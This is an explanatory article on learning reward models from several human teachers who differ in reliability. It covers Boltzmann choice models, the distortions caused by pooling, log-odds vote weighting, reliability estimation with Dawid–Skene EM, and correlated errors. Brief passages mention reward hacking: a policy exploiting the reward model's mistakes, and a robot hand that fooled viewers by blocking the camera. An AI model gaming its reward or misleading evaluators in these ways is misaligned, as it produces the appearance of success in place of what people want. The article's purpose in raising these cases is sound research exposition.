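# Reward learning from several teachers of unequal expertise and reliability

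## How rewards are learned from people, and why they are treated as one teacher

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that use people's judgements to infer what counts as a good result, instead of following a scoring rule written by a programmer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions. The judgements come from many people, including crowdworkers paid by the task, specialists who charge far more, and sometimes the researchers themselves. These people know different things, read with different amounts of care and want somewhat different answers, but the usual mathematical model treats their judgements as if they all came from one person. Work on reward learning from several teachers tries to correct this. A "teacher" is any source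 of feedback that the learner can ask for a judgement.

### From comparisons to behaviour

Developers use human judgement because many goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Nobody knows how to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough approximation may score well without doing what people want. But people can look at two attempts and say which is better.

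Most later work follows their procedure. In each pairwise comparison, a teacher sees two samples of the system's behaviour and says which they prefer. In 2017 the samples were one- or two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and a contractor needed three to five seconds for each answer. A learning algorithm then fits a reward model, a function that scores behaviour, so that its scores predict the teachers' choices. Meanwhile a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy, the part of the system that decides what to do, to earn high scores. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a simulated one-legged robot could do backflips without anyone having written a reward for them.

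With language models, the samples are pieces of text. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public collection of people's judgements on chatbot answers. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma"; the other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that such facts change and are worth checking. The teacher preferred the second. Developers usually build the reward model from a language model by replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number. They train it until preferred answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. When they train the policy on those numbers, they penalise it for straying far from the starting model, because a policy trained hard for high scores will learn to produce text that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

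Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly from the comparisons. As Liu and colleagues point out, it keeps the same assumptions about how people choose, so it has the same problem with unequal teachers.

### How a teacher chooses

A choice is only informative if the learner has some theory of how choices relate to the reward. The theory has to allow for mistakes, or the first pair of contradictory answers would break it. The standard one is the Boltzmann-rational teacher, who picks the better of two options with probability

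$$P(\text{picks the better option}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\Delta}}$$

Here Δ is the utility gap, the difference in true reward between the options, and β is the rationality parameter, which measures how closely the teacher's choices follow the reward. A teacher with β = 0 chooses at random, while one with a very large β almost always chooses the option with the higher reward.

Take two options one unit apart. For a teacher with β = 0.5, the exponential term is e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61, and the probability of a correct choice is 1/1.61, or about 62%. For a teacher with β = 4 it is e^(−4) ≈ 0.018, which gives about 98%. Other gaps change the picture a good deal:

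| Utility gap Δ | Teacher with β = 0.5 | Teacher with β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 51% | 60% |
| 1 | 62% | 98% |
| 3 | 82% | over 99.9% |

Even the good teacher is wrong four times in ten when two options are nearly equal, so we learn little from a teacher's error count unless we know how hard the questions were. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) concede that the formula misses much of how people decide. They credit its success to the single property that mistakes are most common when the options are close in value.

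To fit the reward model, the learner looks for the reward function r under which the recorded choices are most probable. With σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)), it maximises the sum, over all comparisons, of

$$\log \sigma\big(r(\text{preferred}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

This expression omits β. With only one teacher, the omission does not matter, because the choice formula contains only the product βΔ. Doubling β and halving every reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so the learner can set β to 1 and rescale the rewards to compensate. This does not work for two teachers with different values of β. The β of 4 is eight times the β of 0.5, and no choice of units makes both equal to 1.

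Real people also depart from the formula in ways that a single β cannot capture. Christiano and colleagues assumed that every contractor had the same 10% chance of answering at random, however obvious the question, so even a perfect judge would answer correctly only 95% of the time.

### One imaginary person

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) writes the data-collection step as y = f(H, x, ε), where the feedback y depends on a human H, an example x and random noise ε. Because the formula has only one H, any difference between two people's answers has to be treated as noise. Freedman and colleagues call this the single-teacher assumption and describe the assumed teacher as "one canonical human teacher with fixed noise properties". In practice, the assumption takes the form of pooling. *Hidden Consensus*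 (2026) summarises the standard pipeline as collecting everyone's comparisons and fitting one reward model to them, which can bias the learned reward.

The people who built the early systems knew that their teachers disagreed. Freedman and colleagues compiled figures from three language-model projects from 2020 to 2022, in which teachers disagreed with one another, or with the researchers, on 23% to 37% of comparisons. The oldest of the three, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), gives the fullest account. Hired teachers compared summaries of Reddit posts and agreed with each other 72% of the time. On one subset of the data, they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers, who had written the instructions, agreed among themselves only 73% of the time. When the researchers discussed a comparison, their agreement rose to about 95%. This is some evidence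 that they had been overlooking things, since differences in taste should be harder to resolve by discussion, though colleagues can also persuade each other on matters of taste.

Pooling persisted partly because of money. The summarisation team usually bought only one answer per comparison so that it could cover as many comparisons as possible, and disagreements between teachers don't show up when each question is asked once. The team also gave a shared set of questions to several teachers to check their agreement. On those questions, a majority vote of three teachers matched the researchers 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single teacher. Leaving out the workers with the poorest agreement did not improve the reward model. Exclusion also discards whatever those workers got right, but the result suggests that knowing who is unreliable does not automatically help.

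Agreement has not obviously risen since. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of real work tasks, experts in the relevant occupation compared finished work. They averaged over an hour per comparison and agreed 71% of the time. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts with at least a master's degree compared long research reports, with three experts judging each pair. Agreement over 5,651 pairs was 71.4%, and all three experts chose the same report in 57.8% of cases. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) found agreement of around 80% on legal answers that people judged with the help of a rubric. *ReFigBench* (2026) found 59.1% agreement on 154 pairs of reconstructed scientific figures, a task in which people often called a tie.

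These agreement rates depend partly on which pairs people compared, so they don't rank the judges by skill. Lv and colleagues discarded weak reports and kept the two best candidates for each question, so their experts faced small utility gaps by design. The Boltzmann formula predicts more disagreement on such pairs, even from people who are no worse at judging. Each teacher's accuracy can also be higher than the agreement rate. Suppose two teachers share the same reward, each picks the better option with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, with probability p² + (1−p)². Agreement of 72% then implies that each is right about 83% of the time, though this assumes that every disagreement is somebody's error.

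### Slips, ignorance and taste

In one comparison from the summarisation project, four teachers chose summary A and three chose summary B, but the vote count doesn't show why they disagreed. The original post is by a woman who dreads shopping for a wedding dress because her mother left when she was 14 and she may break down in front of her future mother-in-law. Summary A covers more of the post but attributes to her a doubt about trying on dresses that she never quite expresses. Summary B is accurate but leaves out most of the story. Some teachers may have skimmed, in which case the sensible response is to ask again. Some may have read carefully but missed the invented doubt, in which case it makes sense to ask someone who knows better. Or they may all have spotted it, and four of them care more about coverage than strict accuracy, in which case the sensible response is to accept that the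 teachers want different summaries.

Slips and inattention are the most ordinary cause. Casper and colleagues list boredom, time pressure and pay per item, which rewards haste; some workers now hand the job to a chatbot. A slip tends to disappear or reverse when the same person answers the question again, so repetition can expose it. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They picked the same side in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better, roughly as the Boltzmann formula predicts. The sample is tiny, and switching to "about the same" counted as a change. Even so, 68% is no higher than the agreement between different people in most of the studies above, so much of the apparent disagreement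 between people may come from individuals answering inconsistently.

People who answer inconsistently are not necessarily careless. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that people often answer without holding any opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They also find that the resulting noise is skewed in one direction, so averaging more of these answers would not remove it. When they removed the most inconsistent people from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts and mean ratings moved by 13 points on a 100-point scale.

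A teacher who lacks a fact, by contrast, will give the same wrong answer each time, and so will everyone else who lacks it. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which teachers watched flat images of a robotic hand that was meant to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because on the screen that looked like reaching for it. In another study they cite, people who checked model-written summaries with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors. The Boltzmann formula cannot represent the most severe errors of this kind, because it always gives the teacher at least a 50% chance of choosing the better of two answers, whereas a plausible falsehood can fool a teacher nearly every time. A single β also cannot represent a teacher whose reliability varies by subject, such as someone who knows law but no chemistry.

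The remaining source of disagreement is different values, including taste. A divergent preference is an answer that correctly reports what the teacher wants but differs from what most others want. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. They found real splits, beyond slight leanings, in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. They then read samples of the disputed pairs and assigned one or more causes to each. Length was the most common cause, at 38% and 44%. For example, when asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one model wrote 356 words and another wrote 53, and people differed over which answer they liked. Errors in the answers were a cause in only 14% and 24% of the sampled pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from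 individual preferences.

The conclusion is probably too strong. They inferred causes from the texts without asking the people who had judged them, and the texts can't show whether those people were paying attention. If someone clicked at random on the necklace question, the disagreement would still look like a dispute about length. But carelessness alone can't easily explain the broader pattern. Lv and colleagues found that their experts agreed more about reports on law and science than about reports on the arts and daily life, where one would expect taste to matter most.

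Some disagreements arise because people interpret the question differently. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the subject, sorts the causes of disagreement into the material, the task and the people, and notes that these interact. In each dataset that Zhang and colleagues studied, about a fifth of the disputed pairs involved a prompt with two reasonable readings. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The learner cannot tell this kind of disagreement from a difference in values, though a better-worded question might bring people who had interpreted it differently into agreement.

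### What a shared reward leaves out

Most methods for learning from unequal teachers give each teacher a separate β but keep a single reward for everyone. Freedman and colleagues explicitly assume that teachers share one unknown utility function and differ only in how well they report it. They leave the question of how to combine conflicting values to social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. This restriction makes the problem tractable, but it means the learner must attribute all disagreement to slips or missing knowledge. If a teacher sincerely prefers the short answer about necklaces and most others prefer the long one, the learner can only treat that teacher as unreliable.

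A learner with several teachers has four tasks. It has to weight their answers so that more reliable teachers influence the reward model more. To do this, it must estimate each teacher's reliability, usually without a list of correct answers to check against. Because answers cost money, it should also choose whom to ask next. Finally, it has to decide what explains a disagreement, such as an error or a difference in taste. The other three tasks depend on this one, because a learner that mistakes a difference in taste for an error will assign a low β to a teacher who answered perfectly, discount their answers, and may stop asking them.

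## How a teacher's reliability sets the weight of an answer

Weighting is the simplest of these tasks if the learner already knows how reliable each teacher is, so we will assume for now that it does. In the early 1980s, economists and political scientists solved a version of this problem for groups voting on a question with one right answer.

### Votes on a question with one right answer

Take a question with two possible answers, A and B, which are equally likely to be right before anyone votes. Each teacher has an accuracy p, the probability of giving the right answer, and their errors are independent. A vote for A from a teacher with p = 0.9 is nine times as likely if A is right (0.9) as if B is right (0.1). By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, that vote multiplies the odds on A by nine, or in general by p/(1−p). A vote for B divides the odds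 by the same kind of ratio. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

$$\ln(\text{odds on A}) = \sum_{\text{votes for A}} \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \;-\; \sum_{\text{votes for B}} \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The best weight for a teacher's vote is ln(p/(1−p)), the teacher's log-odds of being right. The group should choose A if the weighted total is positive and B if it is negative. In *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), Nitzan and Paroush studied this problem for people with the same objectives but unequal abilities. Shapley and Grofman state the rule in this form in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984).

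A teacher who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln 9, or 2.20, while one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. The stronger teacher outweighs five of the weaker ones, whose weights total 2.03, but not six, whose weights total 2.43. A teacher who is right 50% of the time gets no weight. Below 50% the weight is negative, because a teacher who is usually wrong is still informative if the learner knows that they are usually wrong. The weight also rises steeply near certainty. Going from 60% to 70% adds 0.44, while going from 98% to 99.9% adds about 3.

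Shapley and Grofman work through a group of five people, two of them right 90% of the time and three right 60% of the time. If one of the two best members decides alone, the group is right 90.0% of the time. A majority vote is right only 87.7% of the time, since the three weaker members can outvote the two stronger ones. Log-odds weights raise the group's accuracy to 92.7%. With these weights, the two strong members decide whenever they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

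A teacher's weight depends only on their own accuracy, but its effect on the result depends on the other teachers' weights. If three teachers have accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, their weights are 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85. The third teacher's weight is larger than the other two combined, so the third teacher's answer always decides the result. If the weakest teacher improves to 65%, their weight becomes 0.62. Any two teachers can then outvote the remaining one, so the best rule is an ordinary majority vote.

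### From votes to rewards

These weights carry over directly to pairwise comparisons. For a Boltzmann-rational teacher the odds of picking the better option, p/(1−p), equal e^(βΔ), so

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta\Delta$$

Everyone who answers a given comparison faces the same gap Δ, so the weight of each answer is proportional to the teacher's β. One answer from a teacher with β = 4 counts as much as eight matching answers from teachers with β = 0.5. This also holds for hard questions, because a small gap shrinks everyone's weight by the same factor.

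The learner doesn't know Δ, though, and has to learn how much better one option is than another, not only which one won each comparison. In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) handle this by including each teacher's β in the likelihood, the probability of the recorded answers under a given reward. They describe each option by a list of numbers, its features, which for a language model are the values that reach the final layer. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the learner has to find the weights, θ.

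For a comparison between option 0 and option 1, let z be the features of option 1 minus those of option 0, so that θ·z is the estimated gap. Let y be 1 if the teacher picked option 1 and 0 otherwise. The predicted probability that teacher j picks option 1 is

$$\mu = \sigma(\beta_j\, \theta\cdot z)$$

and the learner looks for the θ that maximises the sum, over all answers, of

$$y\ln\mu + (1-y)\ln(1-\mu)$$

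Setting every β to 1 gives back the pooled version. The learner approaches the maximum in small steps, and the gradient tells us how each answer moves θ. The derivative of the expression above with respect to βθ·z is simply y − μ, and the chain rule supplies a factor of βz, so the contribution of one answer is

$$\beta_j\,(y-\mu)\,z$$

The vector z sets the direction of the update, so an answer can change only the weights of features on which the two options differ. The term y − μ is the surprise, the difference between the teacher's answer and the prediction from the current θ. β scales the step, but it also appears in μ, and these two effects can have opposite influences on the size of the update.

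If the current estimate puts option 1 ahead by one unit, the model gives the teacher with β = 4 a 98.2% probability of picking it. When that teacher does pick option 1, the step is 4 × (1 − 0.982), or about 0.07 times z. The same choice by the teacher with β = 0.5 produces a step of 0.19, more than twice as large, because the strong teacher's agreement was almost certain in advance and so adds little information. If the two teachers pick option 0 instead, the steps are −3.93 for the strong teacher and −0.31 for the weak one. A good teacher's extra influence therefore comes mostly from answers that disagree with the current estimate.

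### What pooling does to the gaps

Suppose now that these two teachers each answer half of the comparisons of every kind, and the learner pools their answers. When the true gap is 1, for example, their rates of 98% and 62% average 80%. A single-teacher model looks for the gap at which one teacher would choose at the average rate:

| True gap | Pooled choice rate | Inferred gap | Inferred gap per true unit |
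|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56% | 0.22 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 80% | 1.40 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 91% | 2.30 | 0.8 |

The inferred gaps for the last two rows are in the ratio 1.6 instead of 3. Changing the units can't correct this, because the scale shrinks as the gap grows. Above a gap of about 1, the strong teacher makes hardly any errors, so nearly all the errors come from the weak teacher, and a model with only one teacher fits them with a smaller gap.

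As long as both teachers answer the same mix of questions, pooling still puts the better option ahead in each comparison. But it can rank answers wrongly when the learner adds up the values of several improvements. Suppose correcting a factual error is worth 3, a clearer layout and a useful example are worth 1 each, and the teachers only compared answers that differed in one of these. An answer with the correction should score 3, and an answer with the two smaller improvements should score 2. The pooled model scores them 2.30 and 2.80, which puts the worse answer ahead.

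The damage is greater if the teachers answer different questions, for example because a developer sends some topics to specialists and the rest to crowdworkers. Suppose option A is better than option B by 1, and option C is better than B by 3. If only the strong teacher compares A with B, and only the weak teacher compares C with B, the pooled model infers gaps of 4 and 1.5, so it wrongly ranks A above C.

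Multiplying each answer's contribution by the teacher's β doesn't fix the pooled model, because β is still missing from the prediction μ. In the example with gaps of 1 and 3, this weighting makes the result worse. The strong teacher's answers now count eight times as much, so the weighted choice rates rise to 94% and 98%. The inferred gaps are then 2.79 and 3.88, a ratio of only 1.4 when the true ratio is 3.

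More data does not help either. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that a single Boltzmann model cannot in general reproduce the choice rates of a mixture of such models. Under one Boltzmann model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another equal the difference between their rewards. For three options, these differences cancel when we add them up for the choices 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1, so the product of those three probabilities must equal the product for the three opposite choices. This need not hold for a mixture. The proof gives an example with two people whose rewards for the three options are (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4). Averaging their choice probabilities gives products of about 0.0478 for the first three choices and 0.0491 for the opposite three.

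That discrepancy is tiny, and it comes from people with different rewards. The conflict can be much larger between two teachers who share a reward but differ in β. They are also a mixture of two Boltzmann models, for example one with every reward multiplied by 4 and the other with every reward halved. For options worth 0, 1 and 3, the pooled choice rates of these two teachers imply a gap of 1.40 between the lowest and middle options and 1.86 between the middle and highest, which adds up to 3.26. The direct comparison of the lowest with the highest implies a gap of only 2.30, so no three scores can satisfy all three comparisons.

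What a pooled model learns therefore depends on which comparisons are in the data. Shirali and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation, with enough data, ranks options by their Borda count, here the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers the option to a randomly drawn alternative. This ranking is correct if the teachers share a reward and answer the same mix of questions, but it may be wrong if they want different things. In one of the paper's examples, raising a third option's share of the samples from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data.

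Giving each teacher a separate β avoids the distortion when the teachers share a reward, but it requires a record of who gave each answer. That record is worth keeping for other reasons too. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover even the ranking of options by people's average reward from anonymous comparisons.

### When β is wrong

Because only the product βΔ matters, multiplying every teacher's β by the same wrong factor is harmless in this kind of fitting. But an error in one teacher's β relative to the others causes the same distortions as pooling. If the learner assigns β = 4 to a teacher whose true value is 0.5, it shrinks every gap that only this teacher has judged to an eighth of its true size. On questions that others have also answered, it treats this teacher's mistakes as strong evidence.

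When answers are few, too high a β does further harm because it makes the learner overconfident. Suppose the learner must decide whether option 1 or option 0 is better by one unit. Each answer from a teacher with β = 0.5 should shift the odds by a factor of about 1.6, but a learner that assumes β = 4 shifts them by a factor of 55. With five answers, the majority will be wrong about 28% of the time, and the learner will then hold the false belief at odds of 55 to 1 or more.

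Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. When the teacher makes a mistaken choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the learner's assumed β rises. But if the teacher never errs, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β the learner assumes. They conclude that it is safer to underestimate β than to overestimate it.

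Their simulations support this. A learner had to infer a reward in small grid worlds from five pieces of feedback, using either a default β of 1 or a β fitted beforehand to feedback about known rewards. The fitted value helped most when the simulated teacher was very noisy, and it did about as well as the true value. Assuming too low a value did little harm. In a small study with seven people, fitting β improved learning from demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. Fitting β helped less with comparisons, where people made few mistakes.

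The advice to guess a low β is probably weaker when there are several teachers. These experiments fitted one person at a time, so no other teacher could outweigh a good one whose β the learner had set too low. In a mixed group, underrating an expert gives more relative weight to the answers of people who know less.

No value of β can correct for some errors. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated short-sighted teachers, a fitted β improved on the default, but with over-optimistic teachers it was no better. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that wrongly assuming a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 10 harmed reward learning far more than the irrationality itself. In their example, a short-sighted person walks to the only reward they can see, although a larger one lies farther off. The learner assumes the person saw both, so it infers that the two rewards are worth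 nearly the same.

It is less clear how much a slightly wrong model of the teacher matters. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies learners that watch people act instead of asking them to compare options. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, it constructs a hypothetical person whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the learner's model, but who leads the learner to infer a reward whose squared error is more than half the maximum possible. This worst case requires the person's behaviour to differ from the model at exactly the actions that appear in the data, which is unlikely with a real person.

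They also prove a reassuring result under a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly requires the log-likelihood to curve downwards by at least some amount c as the reward parameters change. The expected squared error of the reward is then at most 2/c times the average divergence between the model and the person, so improving the model tightens the guarantee. Comparisons only partly meet this condition. The Boltzmann log-likelihood curves downwards, but it is almost flat where the answers are nearly certain, which makes c small and the guarantee weak.

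In an experiment by Hong and colleagues, ten people steered a simulated spacecraft towards a landing pad. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the learner's model of the pilot from near-perfect towards an imitation of these people, the inferred reward became more accurate, with no sudden failures. This is good evidence that a more accurate model of people improves reward inference, but it doesn't test using a separate β for each person, because the imitation pooled all ten players into a single model.

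A more direct test would give a learner the wrong β's for several teachers and measure the reward it ends up with. Liu and colleagues come close to this in their work on dual active learning. They drew true β's between 0 and 2, inflated them by random amounts of up to 1, 2 or 3, and found that their method remained stable. But they used the inflated values to choose questions and teachers, so the result has little bearing on how the learner should weight the answers.

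### When teachers make the same mistakes

Both the vote weights and the likelihood treat each answer as separate evidence, which is right only if the teachers' errors are independent. For example, six teachers with 60% accuracy might vote for A while one with 90% accuracy votes for B. If their errors are independent, A is right with a probability of 56%. If the six copied their answer from the same web page, they count as one teacher, and the same votes give A a probability of 14%.

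*Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula for the size of this effect when experts estimate a number, such as a price. If the errors of J experts have a correlation of ρ with one another, *Why Are Experts Correlated?* puts the equivalent number of independent experts at

$$\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.5, five experts are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, a hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two. Comparisons don't follow this formula exactly, but they can have a similar limit. If all the teachers share a misconception that misleads them on one question in ten, a vote among them can't be right more than 90% of the time, however many teachers the developer hires.

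Adding someone who makes different mistakes can therefore be better than adding someone who makes fewer. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds* reports that diversity trades off linearly against individual accuracy when choosing members for large groups of forecasters. A learner that weights teachers by β alone cannot account for diversity.

Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing people into blocs whose errors may be related within a bloc but are independent between blocs. The group finds the best rule for combining votes inside each bloc, calculates how often the bloc is right under that rule, and gives the bloc a single log-odds weight. In reward learning, a bloc might be the staff of one annotation company who trained on the same manual, or everyone who passes their questions to the same chatbot.

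Sometimes no set of weights gives the best rule. Shapley and Grofman imagine three people, one of whom is certain to be wrong on any question, though nobody knows which. The other two are each right, say, 90% of the time. If all three agree, they must all be wrong, so the best rule follows a two-to-one majority but overrules a unanimous vote. The case is contrived, but it shows how heavily the log-odds rule depends on people's errors being independent.

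Grouping teachers into blocs does not correct a mistake that they all make. The teachers who watched the robotic hand on a flat screen could not see that it had stopped short of the object. More teachers watching the same screen would have increased the learner's confidence in the wrong reward. Adding a second camera would have helped more than adding teachers. People who share a misconception agree with one another, so a learner that infers reliability from agreement will give them a high β.

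## Estimating reliability without an answer key

A learner is rarely given the teachers' β values, so it has to estimate them from the teachers' answers, usually without an answer key. The developer can pay teachers to answer some questions whose answers are already known, or compare the teachers with one another. Comparison works surprisingly well as long as the teachers make their mistakes independently.

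### Gold questions and what they cost

A gold question has a known answer, and the developer mixes it in with the ordinary questions so teachers can't tell them apart. If a teacher gets 16 of 20 gold questions right, we can estimate their accuracy at 80%, which corresponds to a log-odds weight of ln 4, or 1.39.

This estimate is rough. An accuracy p measured on k questions has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/k), which here is 9 percentage points and makes the weight uncertain by about 0.56 either way. A perfect score is a bigger problem because the formula then gives the teacher infinite weight, and a teacher who is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting all 20 questions right. A simple fix is to add a few imaginary answers to every teacher's record, such as eight right and two wrong. A perfect score then becomes 28 out of 30, and the weight is 2.64.

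Each gold question also uses up an answer that could have settled something new. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler calculate the best compromise for workers who estimate quantities such as prices. If each worker answers ℓ questions, of which k are gold, the mean squared error of the combined estimates is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\ell-k}\left(1+\frac{a}{k}\right)$$

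The constant a is 2 if workers differ only in how noisy they are, and 3 if they also have personal biases. The error is smallest at k = √(aℓ + a²) − a, which grows like the square root of ℓ. With 100 answers per worker and a = 2, the best number of gold questions is 12. Even then, the result is only as accurate as about 75 answers per worker would give if the developer already knew the noise levels. Half of this loss comes from using answers on gold questions, and the other half from imprecise estimates of the noise levels. The constants differ for pairwise comparisons, but the trade-off is the same.

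Far fewer gold questions are needed if the learner also uses the ordinary answers to judge the workers. The best number is then roughly ℓ/√n, where ℓ is the number of answers per worker and n is the number of ordinary questions. With 100 answers per worker and 10,000 questions, one gold question is about enough. But this reduction depends on having the right model of the workers. When Liu, Steyvers and Ihler simulated workers with personal biases and fitted a model without biases, the best number of gold questions rose to almost half of all answers. Using both kinds of answers also did worse than scoring workers on the gold questions alone. When they asked 155 real students to guess the prices of 80 household items, the students all tended to guess too low, which comparing them with one another could not have revealed.

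Gold questions are also much less useful for ranking fairly competent teachers than for catching people who click at random, because the pairs whose answers everyone is sure of tend to have large utility gaps. At a gap of 3, a teacher with β = 2 is right 99.8% of the time and one with β = 4 is right over 99.9% of the time, so no test of practical length can separate them. At a gap of 0.5 the rates are 73% and 88%, but the developer may not know the right answer for such a close pair.

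### Scoring teachers by their agreement

The standard method for estimating reliability without gold questions comes from medicine, where several people may record a patient's condition and nobody knows which record is correct. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) described it. We could score the teachers if we knew the right answers, or work out the answers if we knew the teachers' scores. Since we know neither, the method starts with a guess at the answers, uses it to score the teachers, uses the scores to improve the guess, and repeats until the results stop changing. Statisticians call this kind of alternation expectation-maximisation (EM).

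Suppose five teachers answer the same six comparisons between an option A and an option B. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that each teacher has a single accuracy and that A and B are equally likely to be right before we see any answers.

| Teacher | Answers to comparisons 1–6 | Accuracy (weight), round 1 | Accuracy (weight), round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B A A B B | 83% (1.61) | 93% (2.65) |
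| 2 | A B A A B B | 83% (1.61) | 93% (2.65) |
| 3 | B B A A A A | 67% (0.69) | 53% (0.11) |
| 4 | A A A B B A | 67% (0.69) | 55% (0.19) |
| 5 | A B B B B A | 67% (0.69) | 55% (0.19) |

In round 1 we take the majority's choices as the right answers: A, B, A, A, B, A. Teachers 1 and 2 match five of these, and the others match four. We convert these accuracies to log-odds weights and vote again. In comparison 6 the majority chose A by three to two, but teachers 1 and 2, who chose B, now have the highest weights. Their weights total 3.22, against 2.08 for the other three, so the probability that B is right is 76%. In the other five comparisons the majority's choice stands, with a probability of 93% or 98%.

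In round 2 we score the teachers against these probabilities. For comparison 6, a teacher who chose B gets 0.76 of a right answer and a teacher who chose A gets 0.24. The estimated accuracies of teachers 1 and 2 rise to 93%, while the others fall almost to chance. Voting with the new weights raises the probability of B in comparison 6 to over 99%. Further rounds move the estimates for teachers 1 and 2 towards 100% and the others towards 50%.

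Six comparisons don't justify that much confidence. The method has found only that teachers 1 and 2 never disagree, while no other pair agrees on more than four comparisons. The agreement between teachers 1 and 2 is decent evidence that they are right if they are careful people working separately, but it is no evidence if both paste the questions into the same chatbot. The table would look the same in either case. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), the key assumption of Dawid and Skene's model is that the teachers' responses are independent once the right answer is fixed.

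The method also has to assume that most teachers do better than chance, because the model would fit the table equally well if we swapped every right answer for the wrong one and changed every accuracy p to 1 − p. Starting from the majority vote normally avoids this reversed solution, but the method can still settle on a poor one. Each round of EM improves the fit or leaves it unchanged. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains that the process may nevertheless stop at a solution that is better only than its close neighbours. The result therefore depends on the initial guess.

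Dawid and Skene's full model replaces the single accuracy with a confusion matrix, a table of how often a teacher gives each answer when each answer is right. Ipeirotis (2011) describes a project in which workers gave websites film-style ratings such as G and X. One worker marked 99.9% of the G sites as G, but also 99.2% of the X sites. If nine sites in ten were G, this worker would be right about 90% of the time without looking at any of them. With the confusion matrix, a vote of G from this worker multiplies the odds on G over X by 0.999/0.992, which is almost exactly 1, so the learner practically ignores it. In pairwise comparisons, the equivalent is a teacher who always picks the first option.

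Later models changed what the teacher's score means. GLAD (Whitehill et al., 2009) gives each question a difficulty and each person an ability. The chance of a right answer is σ(ability × easiness), the same form as the Boltzmann formula with β as the ability and Δ as the easiness. In MACE, a person sometimes gives the right answer and otherwise guesses according to a personal habit, which suits data with many careless workers. Crowd-BT (Chen et al., 2013) is designed for comparisons. It gives each option a score and each person a probability of reporting a comparison the right way round. Someone with a probability of 0.8 will still reverse one obvious comparison in five, whereas a Boltzmann teacher almost never gets an obvious comparison wrong.

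Leaving out question difficulty leads to overestimates of teachers' accuracy. Suppose two teachers are both right 95% of the time on easy pairs and 55% of the time on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Their true accuracy is 75%. They agree on 90.5% of the easy pairs and 50.5% of the hard ones, or 70.5% overall. A model with one accuracy per teacher would need to set it at 82% to match that rate of agreement. Teachers who answer the same questions may still be ranked correctly, but a teacher who receives mostly hard pairs will get a lower score than they deserve.

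### Weights from an eigenvector

EM needs a good starting guess, and there is a way to get one by direct calculation. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, start by writing every answer as +1 or −1. They then compute the covariance of each pair of teachers, which measures how far their answers vary together. If errors are independent, the covariance of teachers i and j is on average

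$$(2\pi_i-1)(2\pi_j-1)(1-b^2)$$

Here π is a teacher's balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on questions where +1 is right and their accuracy on questions where −1 is right. The number b is the difference between the shares of the two kinds of question, so it is 0 when they are equally common.

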